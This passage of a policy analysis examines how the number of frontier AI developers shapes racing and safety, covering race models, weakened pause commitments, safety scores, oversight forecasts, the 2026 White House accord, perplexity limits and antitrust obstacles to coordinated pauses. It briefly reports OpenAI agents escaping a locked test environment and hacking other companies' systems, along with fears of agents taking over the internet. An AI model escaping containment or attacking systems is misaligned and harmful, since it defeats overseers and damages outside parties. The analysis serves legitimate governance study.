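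A monopolist with the money to move faster may not want to spend it on speed. In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, much as a single owner would, and cuts capability research almost to nothing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, merging firms without adding resources slows the race, and giving each firm more resources speeds it up. A profitable monopoly would involve both fewer firms and more resources per firm, so the net effect on speed is unclear.

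The effect on safety depends on how many firms remain. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that they found extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then also spend more on safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

So far, developers have not needed monopoly profits to move fast, because investors have been willing to fund the race. Consolidation has still given some researchers, such as the Adept staff whom Amazon hired, more resources.

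### How the assumptions compare with the market

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first team to finish takes everything. In the market so far, leading models have rarely stayed ahead for long, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have large sales. This looks more like Gan's contest, in which a lab with a year's head start is more likely, but not certain, to win the main prize. When Gan made a head start half as valuable, the risk for three labs fell from 75 to 49 per cent. However, developers act on their expectations, so if they believe that self-improving AI will soon put one company permanently ahead, they will race for a single prize regardless of current sales.

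The basic model also covers only a single race, whereas real developers release several models a year and can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. The danger begins when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. Two equally capable firms can both pause without government intervention if their technology is only a little ahead of safety knowledge. If it is further ahead than a certain point, they race. Gan notes that a slower pace is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide their capabilities.

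Real developers are also unequal, and some of the top ten are most of a year behind the leader. Because developers publish benchmark scores, the public-information case fits best, and in that case only the gap between the top two matters. That gap has narrowed since 2023. By this reasoning, pressure on the leader grew because the runner-up got closer, and it would have grown even without new entrants. Benchmark points are only a loose substitute for skill in the model, but the same reasoning implies that a merger matters only if it changes the gap between the top two. In September 2026, removing the tenth-placed developer on the Epoch index would have left that gap unchanged, while removing OpenAI would have widened Anthropic's lead to about 5 points.

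Enmity also varies from pair to pair. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic succeeds. An American developer and a Chinese one have no such tie, and their governments may care more than the companies do about who wins. A national champion that reached the frontier could therefore add more danger than another start-up would.

Finally, the basic model has no regulator. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance that developers are caught skipping precautions. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed in each round, and an unsafe developer that is caught earns nothing in that round. If skipping precautions makes a developer *S* times as fast and the chance of getting caught is *p*, it earns more than a careful rival when (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than 1, leaving aside what the precautions cost. A developer that is 50 per cent faster loses its advantage once *p*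 exceeds one third.

The number of developers does not appear in that comparison, but it can still affect *p*. Suppose a regulator can inspect four developers in each round, chosen at random, and always detects carelessness when it inspects. With eight developers, a careless one has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, which is enough to deter it. With 16, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and skipping precautions becomes the better choice for a developer.

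## How competition changed developers' safety commitments

In most of the race models, developers take less care as rivals get closer. Possible signs that this has happened are weaker written commitments, less testing before release, release dates chosen to beat a rival, and missing safety documents. Each can also have an innocent explanation. A company may drop a test because it was uninformative, or rewrite a promise because it was poorly worded. Whether a change is evidence of racing therefore depends partly on why the company made it.

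### Promises to pause

A safety framework is a document that lists dangerous abilities a developer's models might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will add if they do. If a model acquires such an ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer faces a hard choice between waiting and going ahead.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

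Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause anyway, and it kept the appendix on competitors in its July revision.

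Anthropic's reason was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if only the careful ones paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, which is direct evidence that rivals changed its safety policy.

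The second promise becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows, because it depends on all of them having strong safeguards. If each competitor independently has a 90 per cent chance of having them, the chance that all do is 73 per cent with three competitors and 35 per cent with ten. Real companies copy one another, so their choices are not independent, but an extra competitor can never make the condition easier to meet.

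OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published ten months earlier in April 2025, lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, still considered the new framework a rollback.

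Google DeepMind weakened and then removed its statement about pausing when safeguards were not ready. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), the company wrote that if safeguards were not ready it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025), it wrote only that its response might involve a hold. It removed that sentence in September 2025 and did not restore it in the 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

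The company still releases a model with dangerous abilities only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, but that body can take rivals into account. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also argues that some safeguards help society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. Other parts of the framework became stricter. The 2026 version recommends stronger protection against insiders who might steal a model, and sets new thresholds for less severe harms.

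Meta's change was mixed too. Its *Frontier AI Framework* contained the promise "we will stop development" if the company could not reduce a critical risk. The corresponding sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) commits Meta only to applying a list of measures, which could still include a halt. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and it is more rigorous in one respect. The old thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the new ones depend on whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is a lower bar.

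Critics disagree about how much the companies gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over whether such policies had ever meant that a company would pause on its own, since earlier writing about them mentioned "escape clauses". Anthropic's own record of changes counts against the argument that they had not, because in 2024 it described "our commitment not to train or deploy" models without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's original commitments were weaker. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a forum post about the first version, points out that the company often used the word "aim" and never used "commit".

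### Testing, release dates and documents

There is less evidence that developers shortened their tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used the model widely before outside testers finished checking it, but this does not show that the tests became shorter.

Full evaluations became less frequent. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between them from three months to six, because the old schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The company had also missed a deadline by three days. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning. It now tests before a new model's first outside release and again if a later version gains significant new abilities. Neither company gave competition as a reason. Progress had also accelerated. At the pace since September 2024, models improve about as much on Epoch AI's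 index in six months as they did in 14 months at the 2023 pace.

Release dates are ambiguous evidence of whether competition shortens testing. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models on the same day in February 2026. At least one of them may have chosen the date with the other in mind, but it could have done so by rushing out an unfinished model or by holding back a finished one, and only rushing would reduce the time for testing.

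Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have no safety framework of their own. None of the nine had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. These gaps may have little to do with competition, since some of the companies never had the documents.

Companies can also do better than they promise. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that this forced OpenAI to pause its model training, even though its rivals kept going. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping its promise to pause alone. In both cases, though, the company was responding to a danger it could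 already see, whereas a framework is supposed to commit the company before the danger is visible.

### Who scores lowest on safety

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the US scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades. The last column of the table gives each company's best capability score from Artificial Analysis in October.

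| Company | Safety score | Own safety framework? | Answered the institute's survey? | Weights of main models | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Closed | 58 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Closed | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Closed | 59 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Closed | 50 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes | Open | 32 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | No | No | Mostly open | 34 |
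| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | Open | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | Open | 26 |

The three frontier companies have the three highest scores. The three lowest belong to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023. The four open-weight developers average 0.64, and the five closed ones average 1.78. Openness doesn't fully explain the gap, because xAI keeps its models closed and still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which are open-weight developers.

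This pattern fits Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, in which newcomers take less care because they have less reputation to lose. It also fits the simpler explanation that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford a large safety team.

Part of the gap may come from how much companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, and the institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. It also had to take companies' statements about themselves on trust. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. The panel might therefore give a lower score to a company whose leaders play down extreme risks, as it did with Mistral.

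Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, because customers who download the weights can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some force, since one indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. But Mistral failed in five of the six areas, including governance, and open weights do not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a policy to protect whistleblowers. Mistral and DeepSeek also did much worse than the others on safety benchmarks, which do not depend on what a company discloses.

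The index does not grade some of the newcomers that matter most here, including Thinking Machines and Moonshot, which ranked third on Epoch AI's capability index in September. Still, the grades suggest that entry since 2023 has added developers that are less careful, or at least less open about their care, than those already at the frontier. The grades do not show that the newcomers made the leaders less careful.

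### The race to the top

Competition could also make developers safer. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that becomes known for a responsible practice attracts staff who care about it, and its rivals adopt the practice to hire such people too. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them.

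This mechanism works only if at least two companies compete for the same staff. A monopolist would have no rival to imitate and less reason to fear losing employees. If Amodei is right, a merger of the leading developers would harm safety in one way that the race models leave out.

Amodei is an interested party. He runs Anthropic, he published the essay the month the company sold about $80 billion of shares, and his argument justifies building a technology that he considers dangerous. He names no practice or rival in his account of the recruits, so outsiders cannot check it. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company influences others most when it leads, which speeds up the whole field.

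Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a practice spreading between developers. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published a framework. Anthropic says it wanted to offer an example that others could draw on. Google DeepMind's first framework, published eight months after Anthropic's, cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, so at least some of the spread was due to imitation.

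Government action explains much of the later spread of safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to write them, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish them. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines. In its index, the five companies with a framework are all American-owned, and the four without one are Chinese or French. This split could have arisen because the practice spread among companies that recruit from the same pool, or because of American law.

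Exceptions can spread in the same way. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, Google DeepMind removed its hold in September 2025, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, and Meta changed its wording in April 2026. Each company that stops promising to wait gives the others one more rival that might not wait, which makes their own promises harder to keep, though these dates do not prove that the companies copied one another.

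### Other causes

In February 2026, Anthropic faced pressure from the government as well as from competitors. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Rules binding every developer must have looked less likely, and Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as one of its reasons for changing its safety commitments.

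Anthropic's models were also approaching one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to the degree that would trigger further requirements, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The old commitments were about to become harder to meet, which would have given even a company with no rivals a reason to replace them, although such a company would have lost less by waiting.

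Since the first safety frameworks, more developers had also come close to the leader, the leader's margin had shrunk, and progress had sped up. Because these changes happened together in the only frontier market, the effect of the number of developers cannot be isolated.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both faced the same rivals and pace of progress, which suggests that their own decisions account for much of the difference. The comparison is loose because the institute added two indicators and a ninth company between the editions.

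The wording of Anthropic's policy is the best clue to whether the number of developers matters. Anthropic promises to delay on its own only if it has a significant lead, and one close rival is enough to remove that lead. A fall from ten leading developers to three would not have made the promise apply again if the remaining three were as close together as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in late 2026.

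## Attempts to oversee and coordinate the leading developers

The leading developers now promise less about pausing on their own, but governments can still require them to slow down, or the developers can agree to do so together. Vipra and Korinek's reasoning suggests that both are easier when there are few developers, because a government has fewer companies to watch and fewer companies have to sign an agreement. Events in 2026 partly tested this.

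### How many models a regulator would have to check

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above various compute thresholds up to 2028. They first projected that the world's use of computation for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of another forecaster's 3.4-fold and the 6.3-fold annual growth from 2017 to 2023. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this computation to train models for release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. Finally, they divided the training computation among models of different sizes. In past years, the models in each tenfold band of size had together used about ten times as much computation as those in the band below.

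If that last pattern holds exactly, the number of models each year that come within a factor *f* of the largest is roughly

ln *f* / *s*

where *s* is the largest run's share of the year's training computation. In the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, *s* is about 16 per cent. The formula then gives seven models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest (a factor of about 3.2) and 14 within a full order of magnitude. Growth in computation doesn't appear in it, which is why those counts stay level. With a fixed threshold, *f* rises every year as the largest run grows. If that run grows fourfold a year, about nine more models cross the line each year than the year before.

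The full simulation gives similar results. These are its median forecasts.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within half an order of magnitude of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 6 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 7 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 8 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 8 |

Suppose checking one model takes a team of evaluators a month. In 2028 the 10²⁵ threshold would cover 48 new models, enough to occupy four teams for the year. The relative threshold would cover eight, which one team could check.

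The formula supports the claim that concentration makes oversight easier. If the largest run used half of all training computation, about two models a year would fall within half an order of magnitude of it, compared with 23 if it used 5 per cent.

The forecast is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 17 for the last column in 2028. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the counts fell inside its ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from those years. The method also gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's count of 24.

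A bigger problem is that the relative threshold would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The largest run Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cut-off would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and most of those models used less than 10²⁶. A regulator might be able to manage checking seven models and still miss most of a frontier company's models.

### How many companies the laws reach

Kumar and Manning counted models, and a developer usually releases several, so there are fewer developers than models. If each developer had released five models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, the 77 forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about 15 developers. Some of these developers are Chinese companies that may not offer their models in Europe.

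The American state laws cover fewer developers. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar thresholds in its amended form. Of the ten leading developers in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba or their parent companies clearly meet the revenue threshold. Outsiders can't be sure which of them have passed the compute threshold. A reasonable guess is that each law covers between five and ten companies, few enough for a small office to get to know well.

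### From a staff petition to a White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

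The statement committed no company to anything. It did establish that senior people at rival companies describe the problem in the same way, and much as the race models do. An earlier petition is a warning about how little that can achieve. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused, as Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

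Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn about these problems from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two would be useful.

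He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

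Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that it had begun working with these embedded evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators' access makes the other two steps more credible, since rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it. But the evaluators may know more than they can publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study showed.

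On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems
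- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

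The accord is some evidence that having few developers makes coordination easier. Five of the ten leading developers signed it within weeks of Amodei's essay, with all their representatives in one room. The other five (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines) did not sign. The speed may be due as much to the modest terms and the president's desire for a ceremony as to the small number of companies involved.

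### Should developers limit pretraining?

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something closer to a speed limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text after pre-training. A model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

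−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

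Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that a discussion of perplexity could further the companies' accord to set standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

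On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes these drawbacks.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that, in OpenAI's own data, the company's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap on loss would have done little to slow the company. Pre-training has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a cap would now have more effect.

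Kaplan's second point was that a company could change its training so that the model's perplexity looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be very capable. An auditor would spot that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

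Kaplan's third objection was that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that developers could use the time to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting build-up of unused improvements an overhang. A company that later broke or left the agreement could apply them all at once and catch up with its old trend.

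Larsen and colleagues still favoured the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, which Pachocki hadn't arranged for. They thought outsiders could easily make a shared test set, which would solve the problem of each company now measuring loss on its own code. Kaplan also wants developers to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had mentioned "other measurements" too, so the two were closer than they seem in the exchange.

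By early December, the 2026 initiatives had produced the following.

| Initiative | What it commits anyone to | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Nothing | The signatories' request went to the US government |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, morally, to four layers of control and regular meetings | Altman proposed perplexity as a subject for standards |
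| Loss limits, November and December | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves |

The most dramatic step was a pause at OpenAI that nobody had negotiated. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", The Rupture Brief reports. They named no outside verifier. If their account is right, a developer stopped while its rivals kept going, though only after its own agents had caused harm.

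### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Loss limits, shared standards and joint pauses are all agreements between competitors, which are suspect under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among rivals to stop making new products.

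Alaga and Schuett had proposed such a pause in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their proposal, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead, a researcher on AI and antitrust, compared the legal risk of several ways to organise these pauses.

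| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | The developers have no contract with one another, but one firm's failed test still cuts the others' output |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | High | A court could treat it as an output restriction, illegal per se |
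| A statute requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, also raise the legal risk. Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost could owe three times the damages. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve the arrangement.

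A merger would remove this problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI were one company, pausing both laboratories would be an internal decision, and Section 1 covers only agreements between separate firms. This is a safety argument for consolidation that the race models don't include. Competition authorities could still block the merger, and it would hurt customers in other ways.

Less ambitious cooperation carries less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power for safety work, building shared test models and setting technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they limited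 the tests to those models.

Uncertainty about antitrust law deters companies from cooperating even where the law would probably allow it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members share some information about suspected distillation, but according to Meserole they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Companies that don't want to slow down may also use antitrust law as an excuse, and the article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation too.

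Felstead and the authors at Just Security discuss several remedies:

- The Department of Justice and the FTC could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones, from 2000, in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. Guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs.
- Companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance, but an answer often takes months.
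- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses linked to a specific danger.
- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law.

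A bill that follows the 2015 model is before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect cooperation against six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, theft of models by China and three other countries, and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies could also agree to delay a model. They would have to notify the Department of Justice first, and prove in any lawsuit that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. The Just Security article on the bill is not neutral, because its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and their institute advised the sponsors. Even so, the bill would remove the main legal obstacle to a pause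 among American companies.

### The outsider problem

An agreement binds only the developers that sign it. Suppose the leaders halt development for six months, while a developer three months behind them doesn't sign and continues at its usual speed. It would catch up after three months and be three months ahead when the leaders resume.

More generally, if the outsider is *g* months behind, it catches up after

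*g* / (*v* − *u*)

months, where *v* is the outsider's speed and *u* is the signatories', both as fractions of the normal pace. If *u* is at least as large as *v*, it never does. If the signatories slow to half speed instead of stopping, a three-month lead lasts six months.

The developers that matter for a pause are therefore those that trail the leader by no more than the length of the pause. The table applies this to Epoch AI's ranking of 1 September 2026, with the gaps between developers converted into months at the recent rate of progress.

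| Length of pause | Developers within that distance of the leader | Those outside the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 | None |
| Six months | 6 | Moonshot and Alibaba |
| One year | 10 | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines |

By this measure, the signatories could have stopped in September for three months without an outsider overtaking them, but not for six. Their lead is shrinking. In early December, Raschka estimated that Moonshot's newest model was about three months behind, so even a three-month halt might now use up the whole lead. Meserole estimates the American lead at four to six months, down from 12 to 18.

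Developers that are further behind than the length of a pause don't affect it, however many there are. Companies two years behind would not affect a six-month pause, but a single company two months behind would undermine it. Merging the leading developers would not solve this. If Anthropic bought OpenAI, one fewer company would have to agree to the pause, but Moonshot would be as close behind as before.

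The example probably exaggerates the danger, because followers get some of their speed from copying the leaders. If the leaders stop releasing better models, followers have nothing new to distil and fewer published results to copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If that is how Moonshot kept up, a pause might let it catch up but not pull ahead. By Tadepalli's formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing and nobody to copy would move at 35 per cent of normal speed. At that pace, it would take almost nine months to close a three-month gap.

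The overhang also benefits the signatories, because a company that has kept doing research during a pause can quickly regain its lead afterwards. But the faster it does so, the less the pause has achieved for safety.

Amodei would protect the lead by slowing the outsiders. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. In the formula, tighter controls reduce *v*. If the controls halved the pace of Chinese developers, a three-month lead would survive a six-month halt. The controls might also make the Chinese government less willing to join an agreement.

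### Objections to the 2026 proposals

Critics object that the leading companies are writing their own rules. Under the accord, the signatories will set standards at their own meetings. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection in its comments on a proposed federal framework. The framework relied on tests for dangerous abilities that nobody had agreed on yet, and a government centre would develop them with the firms being tested. Several provisions depended on the term "severe risk", which was not defined.

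Rules that suit large companies could also reduce the number of developers. If four layers of control cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 8 per cent of Cohere's. If Congress turned the accord into law without exempting smaller firms, entering the market would cost more.

The argument for involving the leading companies in writing the rules is that few people elsewhere have ever trained a frontier model, so the government would otherwise be guessing. Amodei's position also differs from what a company seeking protection would normally want. In November he proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He wants states to remain free to go further, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies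 from lawsuits. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants lighter rules for itself, but it doesn't remove the burden on smaller firms.

Another criticism is that the accord leaves out Chinese developers and most developers of open-weight models. Adding them would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator inside Z.ai could watch it train a model, but once Z.ai published the weights, anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards. The best argument for a narrow agreement is that new dangerous abilities have so far appeared first at the leading closed developers. If those companies test carefully and restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, everyone else gets a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

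The accord is also voluntary. Companies face no penalty for breaking it, and several rewrote earlier safety promises when those became inconvenient. Amodei's answer is verification, because a company finds it harder to abandon a promise quietly when outsiders work in its offices. This works only if the evaluators can report what they see and other companies accept them. More fundamentally, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while calling for pacing, which encourages others to do both. By Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place, so Anthropic could slow down without giving up its influence.

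### The United States and China

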